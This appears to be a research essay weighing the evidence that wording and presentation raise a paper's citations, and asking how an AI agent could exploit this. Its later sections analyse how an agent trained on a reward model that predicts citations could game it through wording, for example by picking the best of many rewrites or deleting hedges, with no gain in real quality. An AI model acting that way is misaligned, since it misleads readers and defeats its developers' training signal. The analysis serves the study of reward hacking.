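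Writing style can also be a sign of good research without being the reason for a paper's success. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) covers papers from three online archives. Among papers written without AI help, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers written with a language model's help, the relationship was reversed. This suggests that complex writing used to go with stronger research, until language models made it easy for anyone to produce. If editors and referees simply rewarded complex writing, it should have helped both groups. However, researchers who use these tools may differ from those who don't, and the study measured complexity rather than storytelling.

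## How much of the link is caused by the wording?

An experiment with economists showed that better writing makes specialists judge a paper more favourably. But neither that experiment nor similar ones with students measured citations, so the share of the link that wording causes has to be inferred. It is probably much smaller than the raw correlations suggest.

The topic, the journal, the team and the strength of the result can each affect both a paper's writing and its citations. Money can too, because it pays for language editors as well as data.

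Researchers can adjust for the journal, the number of authors and, roughly, the topic, but they rarely know which authors had help with editing and seldom have a good measure of how strong a result is.

### A 20 per cent gap that shrinks to 5 per cent

Suppose clear writing raises citations by 5 per cent. Strong papers average 20 citations if unclear and 21 if clear, while weaker papers average 10 and 10.5. Suppose also that good researchers tend to be good writers, so 60 per cent of the clear papers are strong, compared with 40 per cent of the unclear ones.

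| | Clear writing | Unclear writing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong papers | 600 papers, average 21 | 400 papers, average 20 | 5% |
| Weaker papers | 400 papers, average 10.5 | 600 papers, average 10 | 5% |
| All papers | 1,000 papers, average 16.8 | 1,000 papers, average 14 | 20% |

A comparison of all clear papers with all unclear ones shows a 20 per cent gap in citations, mostly because the clear group contains more strong papers.

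Researchers could recover the true 5 per cent only if they knew which papers were strong. If they relied on a reviewer who misclassified one paper in five, the gap would still be 13 per cent among the papers the reviewer called strong and 17 per cent among the rest. So adjusting for a rough measure of strength removes only part of the bias. Most studies of wording had no such measure, although the study of rhetorical style at ICLR did adjust for reviewers' scores.

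Difficult writing can also appear to help because the research is stronger. Kousha and Thelwall compared the difficulty of abstracts with quality scores that Thelwall had given the papers, using 500 papers from each of several health and life science fields. Papers with harder abstracts scored slightly higher, with correlations of 0.12 in clinical medicine and 0.14 in psychology, but only 0.04 in public health.

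If quality correlated at 0.5 with citations, and difficulty had no effect of its own, those first two figures would produce correlations of 0.06 to 0.07 between difficulty and citations. Many of the published correlations that link difficult abstracts to more citations are about that size. However, the wording may have influenced Thelwall's scores too.

### How journals can reverse the link

Comparing papers within one journal removes some of these differences but can create a new bias. Suppose a journal receives the 2,000 papers in the table. It accepts every strong paper but accepts weaker ones only if they are clear. Its unclear papers are then all strong and average 20 citations, while its clear papers include both strong and weaker ones and average 16.8. The clear papers have 16 per cent fewer citations, even though clear writing raised each one's citations by 5 per cent.

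Collider bias arises when two features both help a paper get into the sample, so a paper in the sample that lacks one usually has the other. Real journals don't select papers this strictly, but a milder version of the bias could help explain why Sienkiewicz and Altmann found more citations for harder abstracts within most journals.

### Editing economics papers

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving different readers different versions of the same paper. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, did this with 30 papers by economics PhD students at New Zealand universities. For each paper, two professional editors spent a total of six hours improving the writing, mainly in the title, abstract and introduction. The students then checked that the meaning had not changed.

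The researchers randomly sorted the papers into sets of ten, with five originals and five edited versions, and gave one set to each of 30 economists. No set contained both versions of the same paper. The economists did not know about the editing, and only six guessed that the project was about writing quality.

The economists rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they put the probability that they would accept a paper for a conference at 59 per cent for the originals and 67 per cent for the edited versions. Their estimate of a paper's chance of appearing in a good journal rose from 33 to 37 per cent with editing. They said they would be 5 percentage points less likely to reject an edited paper without sending it to referees, but that difference could be due to chance.

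These are useful gains for six hours of work. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a study of the *Journal of Human Resources* in which being a former colleague of the editor raised an author's chance of passing the first check by 3.7 percentage points. But their own estimates are imprecise. Given the margin of error, the gain in conference acceptance could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, and the gain in journal publication could be almost zero.

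The experiment is better evidence about rough drafts than about finished papers. No journal had accepted any of the 30 papers, and only four of the 22 students were native English speakers. A separate group of 18 writing experts noticed the most improvement in spelling and grammar. Editing had no clear effect on the economists' judgements of the half of the papers that were better written to begin with, though the difference between the two halves could be due to chance.

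The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper. Conference committees and busy readers often judge papers that quickly, so the experiment is informative about the early steps towards a citation. Readers who spend a day checking the methods may care less about the prose.

Readability formulas would have missed much of the improvement. The writing experts rated the edited papers 1.2 points higher out of 10, but the average Flesch-Kincaid grade of the introductions fell only from 15.3 to 14.7. A study that compares readability scores with citations could therefore find almost no link even if better writing led to more citations.

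The editors may also have changed slightly more than the presentation. Their guidelines were to remove unnecessary hedges, such as "fairly" and "I would argue", and to make sure the abstract gave the question, the method and the main findings. The researchers confirmed that the students had not changed the technical content. But removing a hedge makes a claim a little stronger, and adding a missing finding to the abstract gives a hurried reader more to judge the paper by.

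An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong altered the writing in the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the better-written versions, according to Feld and colleagues. This is much weaker evidence because it tested only one section of each of four papers, and attitudes to plain writing have probably changed since then.

### What readers feel and what they understand

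Ryba and colleagues tested whether readers understood clearer abstracts better. They wrote four versions of each of three abstracts, on social anxiety, solar cells and populist politics. The easiest versions had 110 words, used "we" or "I" and contained no acronyms. The hardest had 230 words and 15 acronyms. They randomly assigned each of 170 third-year science students topics and versions to read.

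The students rated how easy each abstract was and how confident they were that they understood it. They then answered multiple-choice questions on why the researchers had done the work and what its main message was. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 100, and the share of correct answers.

| Version | Ease of reading | Confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66 | 62 | 58% |
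| Easy | 59 | 58 | 39% |
| Hard | 52 | 55 | 41% |
| Hardest | 44 | 49 | 48% |

Students' confidence rose steadily as the writing became easier, but their understanding did not. Those who read the easy version felt more confident than those who read the hardest one but gave fewer correct answers, though the difference in correct answers could be due to chance. Ryba and colleagues' finding that better writing improved understanding depends heavily on the results for the easiest version.

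The evidence is therefore stronger that clear writing makes readers feel they understand than that it helps them understand. That feeling could still affect citations, since researchers may prefer to cite papers they think they understand. But these students were not choosing papers to cite, and most researchers know their own field far better than the students knew solar cells.

Experiments give less support to the idea that longer abstracts themselves lead to more citations. Kousha and Thelwall cite a 2025 experiment by Helbach and colleagues as evidence that longer abstracts do not necessarily increase readers' attention. If that is generally true, the link between longer abstracts and citations is more likely to come from search engines or from papers that have more to report.

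### Adding hype at random

Millar and Budgell, in *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, tested whether hype makes research look better. They chose four abstracts without hype from leading spinal care journals and wrote second versions with six common promotional terms, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence". Chiropractic students in the UK, the US and Canada rated the abstracts on a 10-point scale for rigour, novelty, the researchers' competence and how likely they themselves were to apply the findings.

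By January 2025, 36 students had completed the task. The estimated difference between the hyped and original versions was 0.067 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect of hype did not clearly differ between the four criteria.

This interim result cannot rule out a modest effect. Feld and colleagues used 300 ratings to detect a difference of 0.4 points on a similar scale, and even then the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Millar and Budgell would have had 144 ratings for each criterion if all 36 students rated all four abstracts, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in economics. Their earlier pilot study, also too small, suggested that hype might influence clinicians.

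Some of the added phrases gave readers new information as well as changing the tone. Saying that an "experienced radiologist" carried out the work gives readers a fact about the study, so those who then trust the research more are responding partly to that fact. A cleaner test would add only words like "convincing", which give readers no new information.

### Why citations are hard to test

Like Warren and colleagues' experiments with marketing academics, these experiments asked people for ratings or tested their understanding, and none measured citations. Higher ratings could lead to more citations, particularly if they help a paper get into a journal with more readers, but the size of that effect is unknown.

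One obstacle to such an experiment is the number of papers it would need. Suppose researchers edited a random half of a set of papers before publication and compared citations a few years later. If the natural logarithm of citations had a standard deviation of 1, they would need about 13,000 papers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent increase. At six hours per paper, editing half of them would take about 40,000 hours. Detecting a 20 per cent increase would require only about 950 papers.

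### First place in an email

In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied how attention affects citations. They examined a weekly email from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economists' papers before journals publish them. The email went to more than 23,000 subscribers and listed about 20 new papers on average.

The order of the list depended on when NBER staff finished processing each paper. Authors could not predict it, and it had no detectable link with signs of quality, such as whether a paper had a highly cited author. In earlier studies of other lists, authors or editors might have influenced the order.

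Papers in first place had 33 per cent more views, 29 per cent more downloads and 27 per cent more citations. The view and download figures cover papers from 2013 and 2014, and the citation figures cover papers from 2012 and 2013. Because the order was effectively random, the extra citations almost certainly came from the extra attention.

The exact size of the effect on citations is uncertain, since only about 100 papers were listed first in two years of weekly emails. Further down the list, a higher position brought more views and downloads but no clear gain in citations. The last paper on the list also had more views and downloads than its neighbours. Feenberg and colleagues think this pattern is most likely because busy subscribers skim the list and look mainly at the most prominent positions.

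The result supports part of the argument that a better title could bring more citations, because it shows that more readers can lead to more citations. But it doesn't test wording, since moving a paper to the top of a list shows the same title to more people. Many of those extra readers would have been interested in the paper wherever it was listed, but would have stopped reading the list before they reached it.

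The extra readers a catchier title attracts are people who would have seen the plain title and not clicked. In the NBER data, citations rose almost as much as views, but there is no reason to expect citations to keep pace with views among these more reluctant readers. A catchier title might also put off some people who would have cited the paper under the plain one.

### When polish becomes cheap

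Language models offer another way to separate the effect of wording from that of research quality. Polished writing used to take skill, time or money, so it was partly a sign of a capable team. If polish itself persuades readers, it should work just as well when a model supplies it, but if it was mainly such a sign, it should stop predicting success once everyone can have it.

Many authors now use language models to help them write. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate that by September 2024 these models had modified up to 22 per cent of the content in computer science papers.

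In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues analysed more than 260,000 manuscripts from 2023 and 2024. They found that the links between complex writing and publication, and between promotional language and publication, were reversed among AI-assisted papers. The reversal for complex writing also appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, so it does not depend only on which preprints were published.

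The link reversed, but it should have disappeared if complex writing had only been a sign of stronger research. One possible reason is that authors with strong drafts ask a model for a few corrections, while those with weak drafts let it rewrite everything. The most complex AI-assisted papers would then tend to be the weakest.

Editors and referees may also recognise AI prose and rate the paper lower for it. The wording would then still affect the outcome, but it would hurt the paper instead of helping it as the author intended.

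Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to show cause and effect. They identified AI help from the words in the abstract, so they probably missed authors who heavily edited a model's text. They counted a preprint as a success only if a journal or conference had published it by June 2024, which left little time for the latest preprints to be published, although they adjusted for the month of posting. They also measured publication and referees' scores, not citations.

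The same study suggests that AI tools may change who gets cited. After authors started using language models, the works they cited were about four months more recent on average and no more highly cited than before. Among people who reached papers through Microsoft's Bing search engine, reading also shifted towards less-cited work after Bing added an AI chat tool in February 2023. If AI search leads more researchers to obscure papers, fame may become a less important confounder. The wording might then matter differently, because a search tool can process the whole abstract instead of skimming a list of titles.

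### What a model changes when it edits

In *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, Cong and Zhu (2024) compared original and revised versions of the same abstracts, so differences between authors or topics could not affect the result. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, revise more than 600,000 abstracts of arXiv preprints from 2021 to 2023. Five sets of instructions each had one aim, such as clarity or formality, and a sixth combined all five. The table shows how two of the revisions changed the average abstract.

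| Feature | Revised for clarity | Revised for all aims |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −25% | −11% |
| Hedges, such as "almost" and "largely" | −59% | −59% |
| Words that signal novelty | −20% | −9% |
| Words that signal importance | +58% | +70% |
| Share of adjectives and adverbs | +11% | +6% |

A single request for clearer writing therefore changes several features that correlational studies treat separately, and these may have opposite effects on citations. In Weinberger and colleagues' data, papers with shorter abstracts had fewer citations, while in other studies papers with more promotional words had more. A trial of AI editing would measure the combined effect of these changes, and it could find no effect because two opposite effects cancelled out.

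The revisions also sometimes alter the substance. One of the original abstracts, about a method for training neural networks, contains "We prove that". The version revised for clarity has "Our findings confirm that" instead and drops "provably" from a later sentence. A reader might not realise that the authors had a mathematical proof. If the two versions got different numbers of citations, the difference would not be due to presentation alone.

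GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may edit differently. The revisions also don't show how authors use AI in practice. GPT-3.5 cut words about novelty, but grand claims have become more common in real abstracts. Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) reports on a study of more than 820,000 arXiv abstracts that traces a rise in words such as "unprecedented" to the launch of ChatGPT.

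Even so, language models make an experiment with citations much more practical, because they could edit 6,500 papers in far less than 40,000 hours. The authors would still have to check every change, and the researchers would still have to wait for the citations.

The spread of language models may also provide a natural experiment on help with editing. In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) classified more than a million authors as native or non-native English speakers and found that language models had narrowed the gap in how varied the two groups' vocabulary was. Before these tools, an author without money for an editor might also have lacked money for data and equipment, so a comparison of citations would have mixed the effects of poor English and poor funding. The tools help with English but don't provide the missing funding. If poor English itself was reducing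 non-native speakers' citations, their recent papers should start to catch up with those of native speakers who have similar funding.

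## How far could an agent raise its real citation count through presentation alone?

Better presentation would probably raise a typical paper's citations by about 10 per cent. The gain could be zero and is unlikely to exceed 30 per cent. These figures are partly a judgement, because the known experiments on wording measured readers' opinions and understanding rather than citations.

### Adding up the reported links

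The table combines four correlations between presentation and citations. The low case assumes that wording causes none of each correlation, so the gain is zero. The middle case assumes it causes a quarter, and the high case assumes half.

| Change | Source | Reported link | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title divided by a colon | Hudson | +11% | +2.8% | +5.5% |
| Abstract longer by one standard deviation | Weinberger and colleagues | +7% at most | +1.8% | +3.5% |
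| Two more promotional words in the abstract | Stavrova and colleagues | +9% | +2.3% | +4.5% |
| More active and concrete writing, with more examples | Warren and colleagues | About +30% | +7.5% | +15% |
| All four multiplied together | | +68% | +15% | +31% |

Titles with colons had 52 per cent more citations in ecology but fewer in some other fields, so the table uses the result that covers the most disciplines. The 30 per cent figure for clear writing leaves out the doubtful measure of technical language and assumes that an agent could raise the other three measures together. Few human authors manage that, but an agent could keep rewriting until it did.

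A quarter is a guess, but there are reasons to choose a fraction well below one. The link between promotional words and citations shrank by about a third with only basic controls. It also looks less certain in machine learning, where Qiu and colleagues found that a simple count of promotional words did not reliably predict citations once they controlled for reviewers' scores. But economists judged papers more favourably after six hours of editing, so assuming no gain at all seems too pessimistic.

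### Why the gains don't multiply

Small gains can compound if they are independent. Seven changes that each added 10 per cent would multiply citations by 1.1^7, or about 1.95, so an agent would need eight to double its count.

The gains from separate changes to presentation often don't compound, because the changes work on the same readers. Suppose 100 researchers would cite a paper if they opened it, and 80 of them already do. A better title brings in 8 of the remaining 20, a gain of 10 per cent. If a bolder abstract then brings in the same share of the remaining 12, about 5 more researchers cite the paper and the total gain is 16 per cent, compared with 21 if the gains compounded. After seven such changes the total gain is 24 per cent, compared with 95 if they compounded. It can't exceed 25 per cent, because only 20 more researchers could be brought in.

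Some changes also work against each other. When GPT-3.5 revised abstracts for clarity, it made them a quarter shorter and cut a fifth of the words that signal novelty. In the table, shorter abstracts and fewer novelty words both correlate with fewer citations. Allowing for overlaps and conflicts like these lowers the middle case from 15 per cent to roughly 10.

### Ten per cent in a field where citations vary threefold

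Other differences between papers are far larger than this. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared normalised citation counts in 14 fields, from nuclear physics to tropical medicine, and found nearly the same curve in all of them. The curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the citations follows a bell curve, with a variance of about 1.3 (a standard deviation of about 1.14).

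Later work gives similar values. Evans, Hopkins and Kaube (2011), in *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts*, also found a variance of about 1.3, and *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) gives standard deviations from 1 to 1.2. The review *Science of science* (2022) reports disagreement over whether the curve is the same everywhere, but the calculations here need only its approximate width.

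With a standard deviation of 1.14, two papers drawn at random from the same field and year have an even chance of differing at least threefold in citations. A 10 per cent gain in citations would lift a paper from the 50th percentile to the 53rd, a 30 per cent gain would lift it to the 59th, and even a doubling would lift it only to the 73rd.

Radicchi and colleagues fitted the curve only to papers with at least a tenth of the average citations for their field. In the 2000s, between 10 and 30 per cent of papers had no citations after five years, according to *Science of science*. A percentage gain would leave those papers' counts at zero.

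### Learning from real counts

The same spread makes it hard for an agent to find out which changes work. Suppose it randomly gives half of its papers a new style of title and later compares the logarithms of their citations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of g at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each half needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / [ln(1 + g)]²

papers, where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With s² at 1.3 and a gain of 10 per cent, that is about 2,250 papers in each half. If s is 1.2, it is about 2,500. A 30 per cent gain would take only about 300.

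In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch, Cȏté and colleagues repeatedly took five recent papers from the same journal and tweeted about one chosen at random. This gave them 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls across 11 life science journals. After three years, the tweeted papers had 7 per cent more citations in one database and 12 per cent more in another, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

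Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect the larger difference and 770 to detect the smaller one. These numbers are lower than the formula's, partly because each tweeted paper had four controls. At these sizes, the observed difference would also only just pass the test, so a study would have about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it rather than 80 per cent.

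Small trials can even suggest an effect in the wrong direction. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* covers 177 articles, half of which the journal promoted with a single post. After two years, the promoted articles averaged 5.35 citations and the others 7.09. The difference was well within what chance could produce, so an agent could not infer from it that a post would reduce its citations by a quarter.

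### Thousands of papers, and early counts

An agent that writes 5,000 papers has enough for a proper experiment. It could test several features at once by randomising each separately across the same papers. But if it tested twenty features that made no difference, about one would probably appear to work.

Small gains also matter more at that scale. If the 5,000 papers would otherwise average 15 citations each, a 10 per cent gain adds 7,500 citations. No single author would notice one or two extra citations per paper, but they might affect a training process that adds up rewards across all the papers.

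However many papers an agent writes, it still has to wait three years for three-year citation counts. Readers' tastes may change in that time, so the agent would be learning to write for older tastes. Tastes seem to have changed for promotional words, whose link with citations has weakened over the years.

The agent could use early citation counts instead, but these are noisier. In the neurosurgery trial, articles averaged about two citations after one year, with a standard deviation more than twice the average. Based on the trial's figures, detecting a 10 per cent difference in average citations would take about 8,400 articles in each group after one year and about 3,800 after two.

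Downloads arrive faster still, but they can be a poor proxy for citations. In the five journals that supplied download data for Branch and colleagues' trial, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet. The gain in citations was at most a small fraction of that. An agent rewarded for downloads would learn to attract people who click, many of whom will never write a paper that could cite its work.

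Stavrova and colleagues found the same gap, but smaller. With the controls included, two additional promotional words were associated with 14 to 16 per cent more views on Web of Science but only 9 per cent more citations.

### Competition for references

Reference lists can grow, but authors have limited time to read and some journals limit the number of references. If the total number of citations is fixed, a paper can gain citations only if other papers lose them.

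Suppose a change in style makes a paper 10 per cent more likely to win each place. If only one paper uses it, that paper gains 10 per cent. If half the papers in the field use it, they gain 4.8 per cent and the others lose 4.8 per cent. If every paper uses it, nobody gains anything, although an author who refuses to go along will now fall behind. More generally, when a share p of papers adopts a change with an advantage of g, each adopter's citations are multiplied by

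(1 + g) / (1 + pg)

This also limits an agent that writes much of its field's literature, since its papers compete with each other for citations. If it wrote a fifth of all the papers and gave each one the 10 per cent advantage, their citations would rise by 7.8 per cent.

AI writing tools make it more likely that an advantage will fade in this way, because an agent's polished abstracts will mostly compete with other polished abstracts. Readers can also learn to ignore promotional words, since "unprecedented" doesn't help them choose between search results if every abstract uses it.

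A paper's substance also limits how far presentation can raise its citation count. Researchers cite many papers because they have used something in them, such as a dataset, a method or an estimate. If the text-message trial had enrolled only 80 patients, a plain title might still bring in more readers, but someone planning a national reminder service would look for a larger trial. A method that fails when other laboratories try it might be cited soon after it is announced, but people have little reason to keep citing it once they have stopped using it.

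### Better venues and early readers

Presentation could have a larger effect if it helped a paper into a better journal or conference. Stavrova and colleagues found that, after controls, papers in *Nature* and *Science* had about three times as many citations a year as those in *PNAS*. Much of that gap must reflect stronger papers, but even if publication in those journals caused all of it, the average gain from better writing would be modest.

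Suppose editing raises a paper's chance of getting into *Science* from 5 to 6 per cent, and getting in triples its citations. Its expected citations would rise by less than 2 per cent, because it would usually end up elsewhere either way. Editing can raise the chance of acceptance by more at a less selective venue. In the economics experiment, it raised the estimated chance of acceptance at a conference from 59 to 67 per cent. If acceptance doubled a paper's citations, its expected citations would rise by about 5 per cent. A gain of this size fits within the high case but would noticeably raise the middle case.

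Presentation may do more to raise citations by helping papers get accepted if journals and conferences rely on language models as reviewers. Human reviewers at ICLR did not give higher scores to papers with bolder abstracts, but language models seem easier to influence. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave papers by human authors an average score of 5.69, which rose to 5.94 after a language model had polished 40 per cent of the text. The researchers say this increase could be enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

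*Style over Substance?* also found that all six AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers rewritten in a less confident style than to the originals. Adding hedges to confident rewrites lowered the scores from all three models used in that test, while removing words that strengthen a claim made a clear difference with only one. An agent could therefore raise its score by deleting its hedges, but deleting those the evidence requires would make the paper less accurate.

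Early attention is the other possible multiplier, since citations can lead to more citations, but it doesn't necessarily increase the percentage gain. If each early citation brings one more later, a paper with 10 early citations ends up with 20 and a paper with 11 ends up with 22, so the gain is still 10 per cent. The percentage gain grows only if extra early citations increase later ones more than proportionally, for example if one extra citation moves a paper onto the first page of search results.

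Experiments have found different effects of early attention on citations. Being listed first in the NBER's weekly email increased citations by 27 per cent, while most of the social media trials found much smaller increases. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covers 162 articles, and the promoted and control groups both had a median of one citation after a year.

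Branch and colleagues also review earlier trials. One promoted 24 papers in a headache journal through press releases, graphics, blogs and several social networks, and found 11 to 19 per cent more citations after two years, depending on the database. Another found 12 per cent more citations for promoted cardiology articles, but the promotion included a day of free access, and a critic calculated that the result could be due to chance. A third trial, in which 13 accounts tweeted about the chosen papers, reported a far larger effect, with citations rising after a year by 3.1 for the tweeted papers and 0.7 for the controls. An outside reanalysis found no benefit, although the original researchers stand by their result.

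The NBER result probably differs from most of the trials because the audiences were different. The NBER's email goes to people interested in new economics papers, many of whom write their own, whereas scientists with more than 10,000 Twitter followers typically have about as many followers from the general public as from science. A better title would attract readers from among the people who already see the paper in searches and journals, and they would be more likely to cite it than a typical Twitter user. But the campaign for the headache journal involved far more effort than rewording an abstract, so a 30 per cent increase from rewording alone seems too high.

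### When language models choose the references

All of this assumes that people decide what to cite. Researchers increasingly use language models to find papers and draft literature reviews, and a model may respond to an abstract differently than a person would.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. The researchers showed a language model 30 randomly chosen papers from this set and asked it to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. The model saw each paper's real title and abstract, but with invented authors, a random year and no journal or citation count. The researchers repeated this 120 times with each of 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

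In pilot runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear preferences. With the limit, they kept choosing the same papers. The 12 most popular received between 23 and 30 per cent of the citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6 per cent if the choices had been random. The models' preferences were mostly similar, with an average correlation of 0.65.

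Eight human experts who chose from the same lists showed no such pattern. Their most popular papers received 18.9 per cent of the citations, almost exactly what random choice would give for the smaller number of lists they completed. One person completed 41 of the 53 lists, so the result is weak evidence of how much experts differ from one another, but it suggests that the models weren't simply picking papers that any specialist would find relevant.

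To find out what the models were responding to, Alemohammad and colleagues moved every title and abstract to a different record. Each record kept its invented surname and year, and stayed in the same position in the same lists. For GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, they estimate that 97 per cent of a paper's tendency to attract citations moved with its title and abstract, with a margin of error of about five points. An older model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave nearly the same result.

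This test can't separate the effects of wording and content, because both changed together. To isolate wording, the researchers had each of the 11 models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts, then had GPT-5 mini choose again from the new versions. Four of the 11 sets of rewrites passed the researchers' checks by keeping the same content while sharing almost no five-word sequences with the originals. The choices barely changed, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between the old and new preferences after a correction for random variation. The two sets that changed the choices most, though still only slightly, were the ones that had altered the meaning.

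In this study, the models' choices depended on content, and surface wording made almost no difference. This suggests that an agent is unlikely to gain many citations by swapping one phrase for another.

In each test, the same model rewrote all 120 papers, so no paper gained an advantage in style over its rivals. The tests therefore don't show what would happen if an agent polished its own abstract and the other 29 stayed as they were.

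The rewrites also had to preserve how central each paper sounded to the field's methods, which the researchers measured with a list of keywords. This measure had a correlation of 0.54 with the models' shared preferences. The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D. An agent might describe an applied study as a general method tested on one application. That could leave the question, method, data and results untouched and so change only the presentation, but the researchers did not test it.

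### Two abstracts for the same paper

In an earlier experiment, abstracts written by language models did have an advantage over the originals. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models write new abstracts for 100 papers from the full text. They then showed other models the new abstract and the original as if they belonged to two papers, and asked which paper to include in a literature review. Across eight models, GPT-4's abstracts were chosen between 52 and 82 per cent of the time, and those by the weaker GPT-3.5 between 50 and 67 per cent.

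The two results are compatible. Even a slight preference for one style can decide the choice between two abstracts that describe the same research, but it may rarely matter when a model is choosing among 30 papers with different methods and results. Compiling a real reference list is closer to the second case, although authors sometimes have to pick one of several nearly identical papers.

The GPT-4 abstracts may also have been better. When human research assistants had a preference, they chose the GPT-4 abstracts 65 per cent of the time without knowing which were which, and Laurito and colleagues call the evidence of bias in this part of their study inconclusive. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants preferred abstracts that a model had edited (45 per cent) to those written entirely by a person or entirely by a model (27 to 28 per cent each). *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026)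 reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data and did not detect an extra preference for a model's own writing. An agent would therefore gain little from using the same model as its readers.

Writing large numbers of papers didn't help much either. Alemohammad and colleagues ran 11 more rounds of their experiment with eight of the models, adding 120 papers written by those models each round. By the end, the real papers made up only a twelfth of the collection, but the models cited them 63 per cent of the time they appeared. They cited the generated papers between 27 and 34 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. Fluent text by a model therefore wasn't enough to beat the real papers, but the generated papers may simply have been worse, so this doesn't show that models are biased against AI-written research.

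The study covers one topic and tests only how models choose among papers they are given. It doesn't test whether a search tool would find the paper or whether a human author would keep the model's suggestion. But if models come to choose many of the references, an agent could show them draft abstracts and see within hours which ones they pick, instead of needing thousands of papers and years of waiting to learn what gets cited.

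## How much easier is it to raise a predicted citation score than a real one?

Raising a predicted citation score is probably much easier than raising a real one. An agent can test a new wording against a prediction in seconds, and common training methods can turn a reward model's slight preference for one wording into a large reward. Studies of citation rewards have not yet measured how much easier it is.

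Developers use predicted citations partly because most ideas that an agent proposes during training never become papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose follow-up studies to 4,000 recent papers, eight for each. Rewarding it with real citations would have meant carrying out and publishing 32,000 studies, then waiting years for the counts.

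A predicted score also varies much less by chance than a real citation count. An agent would need about 4,500 published papers to reliably detect a 10 per cent gain in real citations. A reward model gives the same text nearly the same score each time, so the agent can see the effect of a new title after a few tries.

Fast feedback also makes the reward model's mistakes easy to exploit. Suppose rewording an abstract typically moves its predicted citations up or down by about 10 per cent, and these changes are unrelated to real citations. If an agent writes 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest prediction, that prediction will be about 28 per cent above a typical version's, but the chosen version's real citations will be no higher.

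### Learning to pick the more cited paper

To build their reward model, Tong and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers published up to 2024, about 83 per cent of them in physics. The two papers in each pair covered the same narrow subject and appeared at about the same time. One had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30 per cent of the higher count.

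The reward model, called a judge, is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers. It writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The larger of the two main judges improved from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent accuracy on test pairs, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 81.6 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper regardless of which was shown first. The judge scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, which came after the training data ended.

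These results show that titles and abstracts contain a lot of information about future citations. However, in the main test pairs the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The training data also excluded near ties. The judge's accuracy on these test pairs is therefore weak evidence of how it would choose between two similar ideas, which it often has to do when it is used to train a generator.

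### How a slight preference earns the full reward

The generator proposes eight ideas for each starting paper, written as a title and abstract. A smaller version of the judge compares every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, then adjusts the rewards within the group:

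normalised reward = (win rate − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like those with positive normalised rewards and less likely to produce ideas like those with negative ones.

Suppose a group has four equally good ideas that differ only in wording. If the judge ranks them consistently, the rewards are as follows.

| Idea | Comparisons won | Win rate | Normalised reward |
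|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

The rewards would be the same if A were a major advance and D had a fatal flaw, because a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. When only wording separates the ideas, training therefore rewards the wording as strongly as it would reward a large difference in quality. In a group of eight, the top and bottom rewards would be +1.53 and −1.53.

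The same wording would raise a paper's real citations far less than its predicted score. The middle estimate for real papers is that better wording brings 10 per cent more citations. If that is right, the better-worded of two otherwise comparable papers would be cited more only about 52 per cent of the time. Luck and other differences between the papers would decide most outcomes.

The judge, however, could pick the better-worded paper every time, because when it has to name one winner, its best choice is the likelier one, even if the chance is only 52 per cent. Training a judge to be right as often as possible therefore encourages it to always pick the paper with the advantage, however small.

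This is an extreme case, because ideas in a group usually differ in more than wording. If the judge weights the method much more heavily than the phrasing, a bold title will not make a weak idea win, and wording will matter only between closely matched ideas. But all eight ideas come from the same generator and the same starting paper. They may also become more alike as training continues, and wording would then decide more of the comparisons.

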